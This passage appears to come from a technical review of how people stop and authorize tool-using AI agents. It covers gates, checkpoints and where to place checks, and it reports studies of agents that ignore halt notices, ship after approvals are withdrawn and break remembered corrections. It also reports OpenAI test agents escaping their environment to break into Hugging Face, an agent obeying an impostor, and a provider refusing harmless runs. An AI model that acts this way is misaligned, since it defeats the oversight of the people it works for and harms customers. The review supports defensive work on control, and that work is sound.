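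Khan's remedy is a gate called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool performs an action, it sends the gate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if the gate releases the action. The gate works through the following steps:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
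2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

Suppose staff cancel the run at 10:06 and a background process submits the dispatch at 10:10. The gate refuses it at the first step, regardless of how the process survived or whether the model still treats the run as active. Cancelling a run also discards any actions the gate was holding for it, so a manager who approves one at 10:08 can't make it run.

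The second step deals with programs that recover from an interruption by repeating a step from the beginning. It works only if the repeated action has the same key, for example "dispatch order 318". If the program creates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect the repeat. Giving two different actions the same key makes the gate block a legitimate action, but staff are at least likely to notice that.

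Keys apply only within one run. If the old run has already shipped the lamp and the new run submits the same dispatch, the gate treats it as a new action. Staff who restart an agent therefore need another way to find out what the old run completed.

Khan tested the gate with four live models on tasks chosen because they tended to provoke premature actions. An action took effect during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs without the gate, and in none with it. In tests with the frameworks, the gate also blocked late actions from cancelled runs without changes to the frameworks' own code. It still blocked duplicates and actions from cancelled runs after Khan killed it and restarted it from its saved log.

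The gate's logic is small enough to check thoroughly. Khan proved the main properties of a mathematical model of the gate and compared the model with the running code over 12 million operations. The comparison found no differences. Khan had also fixed a fault, found in earlier testing, that could release the same action twice. The proofs don't cover the network, the operating system or tools that act without consulting the gate.

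SoundGate also requires a cryptographic code with each approval or rejection, so that an attacker who can reach the gate can't forge a decision. If a tool can't reach the gate, it must not run the action. An action can wait indefinitely for a decision unless an operator adds a timer that rejects it after a set period.

The gate tracks runs but not the shop's orders. If the customer cancels the lamp and nobody cancels the run, the gate still releases the dispatch. A warehouse system that checked the order's status would refuse it. The gate also leaves a short gap between check and use, because a cancellation that arrives after the release doesn't stop the tool from contacting the warehouse.

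### Permissions that return with a checkpoint

Agents that work for days save checkpoints, copies of their state that let them continue after a failure. A checkpoint can also bring back a withdrawn permission. Suppose the agent saves one at 10:04, when it has approval to ship the lamp at a discount. The manager withdraws the approval at 10:05, and the agent crashes at 10:08. If the software restores the checkpoint exactly, the agent gets the approval back.

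Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for running agents in which a revocation overrides whatever a checkpoint contains. When the software starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint, it compares the saved permissions with the current ones and with the limits set for the task. The copy receives only

saved permissions ∩ current permissions ∩ task limits

so a permission has to appear in all three sets to survive. The software also leaves out permissions that have expired or that allow only a limited number of uses. Otherwise, copying an agent that had permission for one refund could produce two agents that could each pay one. The copy also loses any actions that the model had proposed but not yet carried out when the software saved the checkpoint.

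Zhang reports no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals in a 33-task safety suite. The suite covers checkpoints along with files, code repositories, remote services and much else, so the result is limited evidence for this rule.

A deliberate stop also has to remain in effect after a restart. If it is recorded only in a running program's memory, it is lost when the program exits. Joshi warns that a marker left by a crash can also remain after a person decides to stop, so the harness resumes the work when it next starts.

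Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse anything outside the agent. If the agent returns to its state at 10:04 after shipping the lamp at 10:07, its memory says that the lamp is still waiting, but the parcel is in the post. Agent libOS therefore keeps its record of outside effects when it restores older state. It writes down what it intends to do before it contacts a service, which leaves three possibilities after a crash:

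- If there is no recorded intention, the software never began the action.
- If there is an intention and proof that the software hadn't yet contacted the service, it can safely abandon the attempt and return any permission it had set aside.
- If it may have contacted the service, the outcome is unknown, and the software doesn't repeat the action automatically.

Zhang's system accepts only evidence from the service, such as a receipt, to settle an unknown outcome. It doesn't treat a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as proof that nothing happened. Crewroom follows a similar rule. It logs an action before starting it, and after a crash it tells the model that the outcome is unknown and instructs it to check before repeating the action.

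### Where to interrupt an agent, and what remains

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, argues that an agent has no single off-switch. Its model, tools, accounts and computers may belong to different organisations, and a stop in one place can leave activity running in another. Perez describes stops that revoke an agent's identity and authorizations, stops that cut its permissions or access to tools, and stops in the hardware. An operator can also revoke a credential, close an account or sever a connection, whatever the model writes. Together with the controls on the server, the run and the gate, this gives an operator several places to intervene, though some work can escape from each:

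| Place | Interruption | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Replace the current version | Tool calls that the agent's program has already sent |
| Agent's program | End the run or kill the process | Background commands and other agents it has started |
| Gate | Cancel the run | Actions the gate has already released |
| Tools | Withdraw access to a tool | The same action through a different tool |
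| Accounts | Revoke a credential or close the account | Requests the service has already accepted |
| Network | Sever the connection | Jobs already running at the other end |
| Hardware | Halt the computation | Work that other computers are doing for the agent |

The service receiving an agent's requests may be able to intervene when the agent's owner doesn't know anything is wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

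If an agent is easy to stop, an impostor may be able to stop it. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave up its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Software that accepts a stop command needs to verify the sender, just as SoundGate verifies approvals.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of them. The missing element was mostly the technical means to intervene in incidents involving agents and physical systems, and mostly the legal authority to do so for harms such as fraud and deepfakes. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often stops work, because an incident database contains few cases in which an early stop prevented the harm.

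An abrupt stop can also leave a job half done. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where operators have to shut equipment down in a safe order because a sudden halt can cause the release they are trying to prevent. In the shop, a stop between payment and dispatch leaves the customer charged for a lamp that never ships. Khan gives a similar example of a two-stage payment. If a manager approves the authorization and later rejects the collection, SoundGate can block the collection but doesn't reverse the authorization.

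Stopping an agent cannot undo everything it has done. Khan's examples are a delivered email and a collected payment. Zhang adds data that has reached a recipient, who may pass it on. Restoring the agent's memory does not undo these effects either.

Staff can sometimes make up for an effect with another action, such as refunding a payment or recalling a parcel. Zhang notes that any future mechanism for this would need its own permission and record. The cancelled run can't issue the refund, because SoundGate would refuse everything it submits, so staff would have to start a new run.

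## Does an informed agent stop reliably?

An agent may ship a lamp after the customer cancels the order because it never learned of the cancellation, because it knew and shipped the lamp anyway, or because the cancellation came after it last checked the order. Training might teach a model to stop when it knows about a cancellation and to check more often, but it can't help the model react to a cancellation that comes after its final reply. A single failure rate combines these cases, so the most useful experiments keep the task the same and vary how the agent can find out about the change.

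### Silent, announced and discoverable changes

Santos-Grueiro ran this test on five models, ranging from the small Qwen2.5-7B to Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents had 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a record on a local service. The system prompt allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions it depended on still held. The agent read the records it needed, prepared the change and submitted it. Partway through, usually when the preparation step returned its result, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions, such as the record's version.

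In a third of these runs, the agent got no signal. In another third, it got a factual notice with the result of the preparation step. In the rest, it got no notice but could check the current state with a status tool at any time. The services applied whatever the agent submitted, and a program then used the owners' and services' logs to determine which changes were unauthorized. Except for Claude Fable 5, the table gives the number of runs out of 36 in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorized change. The last column gives the number of runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change.

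| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's row is hard to compare with the others. In the wider study, Anthropic's service refused 107 of the model's 288 runs under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are a skewed sample.

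Most of the unauthorized completions in the first column were not disobedience. In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the agent's tools couldn't show what the owner had changed, so any agent that finished the job made an unauthorized change. Those runs account for 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 unauthorized completions and 21 of Sonnet's 30. In the other 14 runs, the agent could have discovered the owner's change by rereading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of them and Sonnet in 9, and a more careful model could have avoided those completions.

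GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet did about equally well when they received a notice, but very differently when they had to check the status themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 runs and made 2 unauthorized changes, while Sonnet checked in 12 and made 22. Sonnet's weakness here was seldom checking, which a better prompt or more training might fix.

GPT-5.6 Sol's checking didn't carry over to a different job. In Santos-Grueiro's coding trials, the release instructions named a status command. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs in which the release service checked approvals and the owner silently revoked the approval after the agent had read it. The agents didn't use the command before their first attempt to publish in any of these twelve runs. In twelve matching runs where the release service didn't check approvals, all three models published to the live system every time. The code passed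 its tests, so an evaluation of the software alone would have counted all twelve of those runs as successes.

### Notices that arrive in time

The notice column still combines unauthorized changes that had two different causes. Twelve of Qwen's 15 came from replies that requested the preparation and the final change together, so the model could not read a notice in between. To exclude those cases, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which the model had responded identically up to the change and the notice arrived before any write.

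| Model | Pairs | Unauthorized completions without a signal | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | 29 | 0 |

Gemma still made the change in a quarter of its pairs, despite receiving a clear notice in time. The three strongest models never did, which is the best evidence for relying on an informed agent, but the sample is small. Even Sonnet's record of no unauthorized changes in 36 runs with a notice is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

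Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments gave the model only two options, "commit" and "abort". Just before the choice, the software showed it whether a required fact was no longer valid. Qwen committed anyway in 207 of 215 flagged runs. Gemma and Sonnet never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 4 times, and Fable did so in 8 of the 128 runs that its provider answered. Gemma could evidently follow a warning when it had only two options, so its lapses in the longer tasks probably came from the other work those tasks involved.

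GPT-5.6 Sol's low count is weak evidence that it recognizes withdrawn approvals, because it also aborted all 54 runs in which nothing had changed. It aborted those runs because the experiment didn't allow it to recheck the facts. Aborting every run would prevent an agent from acting on withdrawn approvals, but would also block shipments that were still approved.

### Orders to stop

The system prompt in the service study gave the agents a rule for when a change was permitted. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw were bare orders to stop mid-job. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested orders of that kind, mostly on models that are now old.

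The agent logged in to a server and ran a harmless health check, using commands that reported disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. After its first or second command, it received a halt notice telling it to run no more commands and to report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half the runs and as a separate message in the conversation in the rest.

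GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of the 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. The position of the notice affected only whether they mentioned it. The final report acknowledged the notice in all 20 runs where it was a separate message, typically after the agent had finished the work, and in none where it was in the command output.

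Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when it received the notice in command output on the same server, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The first experiment, in which no runs stopped, tested only two models from 2024, so its result doesn't show how agents in general will behave.

The version with the notice in command output is also a harsh test. Nobody had told the agents to expect such a notice, and OpenAI trains its models to give tool output the lowest priority. A model that ignores an unexpected order at the bottom of a disk report may be doing what its developer wanted. That explanation doesn't apply to the 20 runs in which the notice was a message in the conversation. The remaining commands only read information, though, so these runs don't show whether the same models would have kept deleting files.

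Agents may be less likely to stop once they have started a task. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs when a login banner prohibited automated access before it had done anything, but it never stopped partway through a task. The banner was also more conspicuous than a line at the end of some output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfinished work.

Munirathinam then added an interceptor, a small program that scanned every tool result for the halt notice's standard opening line and ended the agent loop when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and never triggered in 60 runs without a halt notice. Without the interceptor, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs of the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and no other model stopped in more than 5 of its 20 runs.

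The perfect score follows from the design, since the model never gets another turn in which to continue. But the interceptor recognises only one wording. OpenClaw's stop command had the same limitation in February.

### Recalling a correction without following it

Some corrections are meant to last, such as "clean temporary files before finishing", but an agent may remember one and still violate it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, call this the "access–compliance gap". From 32 very long coding-agent transcripts, they extracted 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with its user's correction. They used these cases to build 19 new tasks, with 29 checks on whether the agent respected a past correction, and gave the tasks to six models.

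| What the agent had | Checks it satisfied |
|---|---|
| No reminder of past corrections | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The full list of rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus a program that checked the work against them | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents therefore violated 57.5% of the applicable corrections. That figure includes any cases in which Mem0 failed to retrieve the right correction, so it may not be the share of remembered corrections that agents break. The third row is a cleaner measure because the rules were in the model's context, and the agents still violated 45% of them. Shortening the list to the relevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list was not the main problem.

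In the failures that Zhou and colleagues describe, the agent often acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then finished without applying it. Sometimes it treated the rule as less important than the immediate task. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) measured acknowledgement and behaviour separately. On coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and changed their behaviour for 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and changed their behaviour for 94.3%. An agent's acknowledgement, or lack of one, is therefore poor evidence of whether it has changed its behaviour.

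These corrections concerned cleanup, workflow and style, which a model may give less weight than a withdrawn approval. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in both lines of research, suggest this. It made one unauthorized change in 36 runs with a notice. In Zhou and colleagues' later experiments, with Mem0 supplying its memories, it violated 93.0% of user preferences on one set of new tasks and 47.5% on another. The notice was recent and specific, and the system prompt explained how to respond to it, whereas the preferences came from earlier tasks and competed with the rest of the context.

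Checking the agent's work greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. TellOnce turns corrections into rules and, where it can, tests the agent's work against them. With TellOnce, GPT-5.6 Sol's violations fell to 39.2% and 12.6%.

### From a transcript to a gate

How an agent receives current information can matter as much as the information itself. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (September 2026), Zhang, Kweon and Han kept the model and the rules the same and varied only how the task state reached the agent.

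The agent ran a purchasing project over 44 turns. The main version had ten steps, such as selecting a supplier and placing the order, and some had to wait for others. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and sometimes brought up finished work again. To perform a step, the agent wrote a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message. A run counted as a success only if the agent performed every step it should have, repeated a step only when the user ordered a redo, and did nothing else.

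The researchers compared four arrangements, running Qwen3-235B 128 times in each. They also tested a version of the model that reasons in writing before each reply.

| What the agent had | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The project brief and the conversation so far | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus an accurate checklist of every step's status | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| The brief and conversation, plus a directive about the requested step, such as "decline, this was cancelled" | 0.84 | 0.88 |
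| The directive, plus a gate that refused cancelled, blocked or finished steps | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The second row is the most direct test of an informed agent. The model received an exact, current record on every turn, and without reasoning it still failed in nearly half the runs. The fourth row is weak evidence about the model, because Zhang, Kweon and Han calculated that a program with no memory that tried to perform every step the user mentioned would score 0.99 behind the same gate.

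When the model had only the conversation to go on, its most common error was repeating finished work, which it did 70 times in 128 runs. The researchers rewound runs to moments like these and had the model answer again. In 42 of the 52 cases where it repeated the step, its reply never mentioned that the step was already done. It correctly confirmed that the earlier steps were complete and went ahead, checking whether the step was possible but not whether anyone still needed it.

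Reasoning cut the repeats from 70 to 17, which helps explain the rise from 0.38 to 0.80. It also narrowed the gap between directives and the gate until the gap was no longer statistically significant. In a harder version with 15 closely linked steps, directives did slightly better than the gate, at 0.95 against 0.93. But reasoning helped only when the brief stated that each step should happen once. The model didn't infer that rule when an earlier brief left it out. Given only the conversation, it scored 0.27 without reasoning and 0.29 with it under that brief.

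The directive's position also mattered. Moving it from the user's message to the system prompt reduced success from 0.84 to 0.39. OpenAI's ranking would give the system prompt more authority, but for this model it was a worse place to put information about the current turn.

### What happened to the cancelled steps

The cancelled steps are the part of the experiment closest to a superseded instruction, and the results for them are better than one would expect from the overall scores. The user cancelled a step and later asked about its status, and the agent was supposed to decline to perform it. Given only the conversation and no reasoning, Qwen3-235B wrote a line that would perform the cancelled step 37 times in 128 runs. With the checklist, it did so 36 times.

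Almost all of these lines appeared inside refusals. The model would write that the step was cancelled and that it would take no action, but still cite the step's code and work order. Under a second scoring method that treats such lines as mere references, the counts fall to 0 and 1. With reasoning, the counts were 0 and 2 even under the strict method. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B did worse. In the 15-step version, it made 18 such errors with the conversation alone and 34 with the checklist, not counting lines inside refusals.

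The study is therefore stronger evidence that models repeat finished work than that they carry out cancelled work. The user also only asked for the status of the cancelled step, which is less likely to lead a model to perform it than an order to do so.

If the shop's software scanned the agent's replies for dispatch codes, it might ship the lamp even when the agent refused, for example by writing "order 318 is cancelled, so I won't dispatch it". Requiring a separate tool call for each action makes this less likely. Qwen3.6-35B repeated finished steps in 47% of sampled replies when it acted by writing a line of text, and in 2% when it had to call a tool.

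Agents usually followed explicit directives about cancelled steps, and did so more often with reasoning. In the 15-step version with the earlier brief, Qwen3-235B followed 158 of 175 such directives without reasoning and 171 with it, under the strict scoring. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, followed all 42 both with and without reasoning.

### Recent models and revised instructions

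Two benchmarks from October 2026 tested newer models on tasks that changed partway through. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 web tasks in which the user added or replaced requirements. For example, a user might ask for a daytime flight and later decide to fly overnight. Each revision arrived when the agent reached a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results, so agents that took different routes received it at a comparable point.

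The models met every requirement in 28% to 43% of tasks. The benchmark also had another model judge whether the agent's next few actions fitted the revised request. For all five models, they did in 67% to 69% of cases. The agents had received the revision, so delivery failures can't explain the remaining third.

On the simpler of the two task sets, all five models met fewer requirements when the user replaced a requirement than when the user added one, but on the longer research tasks the pattern reversed. Performance improved when the researchers rewrote the request and its revisions into an up-to-date instruction and left the browser as it was. StateForge uses a similar method.

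Coding agents also struggled when something changed partway through a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saved each agent's work partway through a programming task and continued from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. GPT-6 Astra completed 67.35% of the undisturbed tasks and 24.79% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%, and the other 15 systems also did worse.

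The drop covers much more than revised instructions, since only three of the benchmark's 12 kinds of change affect what the agent is supposed to do: newly disclosed requirements, corrective feedback and revised goals. The others include edits by colleagues, altered tools and outdated test results. When a requirement was disclosed partway through, Fable 5.1 earned credit in 16.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 14.9%, while 13 of the 17 systems earned none. To earn credit, a system usually had to succeed both with and without the change.

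Neither benchmark counts forbidden actions, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would ship the cancelled lamp. An agent can obey an instruction to stop and still fail the task because it handles the later steps badly. In one run that Huang and colleagues examined, the cancellation came after the agent had caused an external effect. The agent successfully compensated for that effect but failed the task because the files it left behind didn't pass all the checks.

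The strongest systems scored lower when the change came late in a task instead of early, by 20 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 15 for Fable 5.1. This may be because agents find it harder to adjust to a change after completing a lot of work, but the pattern isn't universal, since a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes.

### Changes after the last look

Much of this could improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the status tool shows that a model can learn to look for changes, and reasoning sharply reduced Qwen3-235B's errors. The three strongest models in the service study hardly ever ignored a notice. A model can also learn to wait for the result of one step before requesting the next, which would have prevented most of Qwen2.5-7B's unauthorized changes.

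An agent that obeys every revocation it learns of can still act after permission is revoked, as Santos-Grueiro's customer-service trials on τ-bench show. In one version, the account's owner revoked permission when the agent checked its status, and the agent learned of the revocation from the reply. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet did not make the change in any of their 12 runs. When the owner instead revoked permission immediately before the first write, the same four models made the change every time. More obedience would not have helped, because they had not learned of the revocation.

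Human approval can make the gap longer. In LangChain's standard approval flow, the model requests a change based on the ticket's state at that time, and the software waits for a person to approve it. After approval, the software makes the change without calling the model again. In 23 runs across the five models, Santos-Grueiro altered the ticket or the permission during that wait. Those runs had 28 changes awaiting approval, and LangChain applied all of them without valid authority.

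A model that checked the ticket just before making its request would have done no better, because the change came after the request. The software could give the model another turn after the approval to check again, but the model would then have to write a new request, and the owner could withdraw permission while that request was on its way.

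## Where in the pipeline must the check sit?

Software can check the lamp's dispatch at any point from when the agent's program loads the order to when the warehouse system records the shipment. A later check leaves less time for something to change afterward. It also tends to have less context, because the warehouse system has the current order but not the customer's message about a sister who may have bought the same lamp.

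In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to a division of roles. The user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the password and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They argue for authorizing each action separately instead of granting one broad permission at the start.

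The table follows the dispatch of a discounted lamp, which a manager has to approve.

| Point of the check | Information available | What can change afterwards | What avoids the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program assembles the context | The instructions, the conversation and the order | Everything, including what the model decides to do | Stored plans and queued requests |
| The model proposes the dispatch | The same, plus the model's reasons | The order, the approval and the request itself | Other agents and background jobs |
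| The manager approves | The request as displayed, plus whatever the manager knows | The order and the approval | Tools that need no approval |
| The program is about to send the request | The exact tool, details and destination | Anything, while the request is on its way | Programs that the agent has started |
| The request reaches a gateway | The same, for every agent that uses the gateway | Anything, until the warehouse acts | Direct connections to the warehouse |
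| The warehouse records the shipment | The order as it stands at that moment | Nothing, if the check is atomic | Other ways of changing the same record |

### Before the request leaves the agent

A check on the context can correct an outdated instruction, but it runs before the model has chosen an action, so it can't check the action itself. Once the model has proposed an action, its own judgement is a poor substitute for a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that a tool call from a model that has read untrusted text is not an authorization decision. The paper examined the default settings of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which are all used to build agents. These defaults control which tools a model can request but leave the developer to decide whether a particular request is allowed.

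A manager may know something that no software has recorded, for instance that the customer has just phoned. But managers take time to reply, and Khan found that another branch of the same run can act while the approval is pending.

The facts behind an approval can also change while it is pending. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. While one agent's transfer of 1 credit is waiting for approval, another of the team's agents transfers 1 credit from a different account and reaches the limit. A check of the accounts finds no conflict because the two transfers change different accounts, but together they would exceed the limit.

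The MasuGate system can deal with this in three ways. It can check the budget again after the approval and refuse the transfer if the credit is gone, make the second agent wait for the manager's decision, or set the credit aside for the first agent and refuse the second at once. In a test with many competing transfers, checking again prevented overspending, but every pending approval became useless because another transfer had used the money first. The other two methods preserved every approval.

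Peng and Wu also ran 256 scripted purchases, without a language model, in which agents competed for budgets and stock. Two existing packages for applying policies to agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, checked team budgets and stock before a delay for reasoning or approval. With Microsoft's toolkit, an average of 12.6 of the 71.6 completed purchases were no longer justified when they took effect. With Omnigent, the average was 41.4 of 107.6. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all justified.

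The researchers chose how to connect the two packages to the database, so a different integration might have performed better. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit for each agent, which was the only limit it checked and charged in a single step.

### Between the agent and the resource

Just before dispatch, a tool call is complete but hasn't yet changed anything outside the agent. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that checks calls at this point because the tool, its arguments and the destination are all known. If a tool can't describe what it will affect, Cordon rejects the call or records a violation.

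American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar check on the order of steps. If an agent requests a transfer before the approval step is complete, the software blocks the request and names the missing step. But if a manager gave approval and later withdrew it, the step would still count as complete unless somebody updated the workflow's record.

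The tool behind a request can change too. Suppose the shop replaces its dispatch tool with a version that sends everything by express courier. The agent's request looks the same but now has a different effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) therefore puts the final guard in the service or in a helper program beside it, where it can reject a call meant for an earlier version of the tool.

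A check inside the agent's own software may miss what happens in programs the agent starts. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, permission rules run inside the Claude Code process, before a tool starts. The operating system separately restricts which files shell commands and the programs they start can reach. That restriction doesn't apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so the two controls cover different ways of reaching files.

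A gateway sits between agents and all the services they use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which the gateway sends the agent's identity, the user's identity, the tool and the arguments to separate software that applies the policy. The design also limits the network addresses that agents can reach.

That limit matters because a gateway governs only the tools routed through it, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out. The paper recommends an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. Its strongest measure is to keep all passwords on the gateway. The agent refers to a password by a placeholder, and the gateway fills in the real one only after authorizing the call. An agent that found another route to the warehouse would then have no password for it.

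*Bounded Agents* (2026) treats the gateway as an addition to a service's own authorization, not a replacement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that controls on browser traffic, tool servers and the objects that a request finally reaches can catch actions that never pass through the agent framework's own checks.

A check in the warehouse system has the fewest gaps, but it still has to cover every way of changing the record. Peng and Wu exclude direct database writes and administrators' scripts from MasuGate's guarantee unless those also follow its rules.

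### The same action under different checks

Santos-Grueiro compared several of these positions directly. The first comparison used a web page with customer accounts, a ticket service, and a service through which agents publish their work. Each of the three systems ran eight cases under four arrangements, for 96 runs in total.

Half the cases were authorized, and all four arrangements completed every one. For the other half, each table entry gives the number of unauthorized effects out of three.

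| Problem | No check | Recheck of the resource | Full check inside the resource | CommitGate plus the full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact changed before the check | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A fact changed after the check | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone had forged a claim | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A required claim was missing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The recheck read the resource's state again before the write. Three of its nine failures happened because the change came between the recheck and the write. Running the same recheck later would not have prevented the other six, because it didn't verify who had issued a claim, whether all the required claims were present, or whether the agent's branch of the work was still allowed to publish.

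The full check avoided both kinds of failure. It covered everything the policy required and locked the record so that nothing could change before the write. Because it differed from the recheck in both respects, comparing the two can't separate the effect of checking later from that of checking more completely.

Adding CommitGate in front of the resource made no difference to safety, but CommitGate could report that a claim was missing. A separate gate is necessary when the resource makes only part of the check. Santos-Grueiro's Git version, for example, relies on CommitGate to verify signatures and to compare the approval with the exact change.

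### Two services and 300 runs

The second comparison better separates timing from completeness. One service held the approvals and another held the tickets. A model prepared a change to a ticket at version 7, and the software then altered the approval but not the ticket. Five models each ran every combination of four cases and five arrangements three times.

Two of the cases were authorized: one in which nothing changed, and one in which a new approval covered the action after the old one had lapsed. The write went through in both, whichever arrangement was in use. The results for the unauthorized cases were as follows:

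| Arrangement | Approval invalid before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Applied | Applied |
| Ticket version, checked during the write (If-Match) | Applied | Applied |
| Recheck by the program sending the request | Refused | Applied |
| Recheck at a separate staging step | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate and a reservation | Refused | Refused |

The version check failed even though it was atomic, because it covered only the ticket. The two rechecks read both services, so they caught an approval that was already invalid. They missed an approval that the owner withdrew after they read it, because neither ran in the same step as the write.

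The reservation worked because the approval service had to recheck its records before issuing one. Every withdrawal came before that recheck, so the test shows that a reservation closes the gap after CommitGate's first check. It doesn't measure the new gap between issuing the reservation and carrying out the action.

The 300 runs also provide less evidence than 300 independent tests would. The model had already written its request when the approval changed, so the outcome depended only on the case and the arrangement. All 15 runs of each combination ended the same way.

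### An approval that lapses during the wait

The test of LangChain's approval step is more realistic because the models chose their own tools. On its own, LangChain applied all 28 changes that lost their authority while waiting for a person's approval. In matched runs, Santos-Grueiro added an adapter that checked the current records just before the tool started, and the adapter refused all 28.

A check just before dispatch was late enough here, since every change came during the wait. But twelve scripted cases on the same software included some that this check couldn't catch. The adapter refused six attempts, and the ticket service, which made its own check during the write, refused three more. In one of those three, the owner withdrew the approval after the adapter had checked it. In another, a tool that nobody had set up for approval tried to change a different ticket. The third request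 bypassed the adapter and went straight to the ticket service.

A late refusal didn't usually end the job. The four hosted models reread the ticket after a refusal in all 20 of their runs and went on to make 19 changes, each with a valid approval.

### Approvals that recorded too little

Moving a check later helps only if the approval describes the action in enough detail. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, and in 12 of them the fault was too little detail. Typically the approval identified a command but left out details such as its arguments, the folder it ran in or the computer it ran on. Even a check at the last possible moment would have found a valid approval and let the action through.

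The vendor applied its label for a gap between check and use to four of the five cases in which an approval remained in effect after a change, and to none of the 12.

Most of the vendors' fixes check one more fact at execution. Some instead expand what the approval records or what the approver can read. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are not a representative sample of agent products. The fault also occurs in software other than agents. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 advisory for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software. Jenkins could rerun a script after an administrator had revoked the script's approval.

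### When current products look again

Vendors' documentation mostly describes how a product obtains an approval, and less often what happens if circumstances change afterwards. According to *Human-in-the-loop*, LangChain's guide to its approval feature, the tool runs once the decision arrives. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, pauses each call separately as it starts, but the tool still runs once the decision arrives.

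Developers can give LangChain a condition that determines which calls need review, and LangChain evaluates it again when the agent resumes. Using this second evaluation to recheck approvals is risky because, if the condition no longer requires review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. LangChain therefore warns that the condition must produce the same result both times.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also pauses the run and resumes it from a saved state. According to OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, developers can let one decision approve a tool for the rest of the run. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar option, called trust, that lasts for the session. A manager who chose trust for the first discounted lamp would not be asked about the second.

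OpenAI's toolkit looks up the decision again when a tool runs. Santos-Grueiro reports that the Python version ties each decision to one call and a fingerprint of its arguments. That would catch a changed delivery address in the request, but not a cancelled order. When Claude Code opens a file, it checks again which file the path leads to. Each recheck covers only one kind of fact, and only on particular tools.

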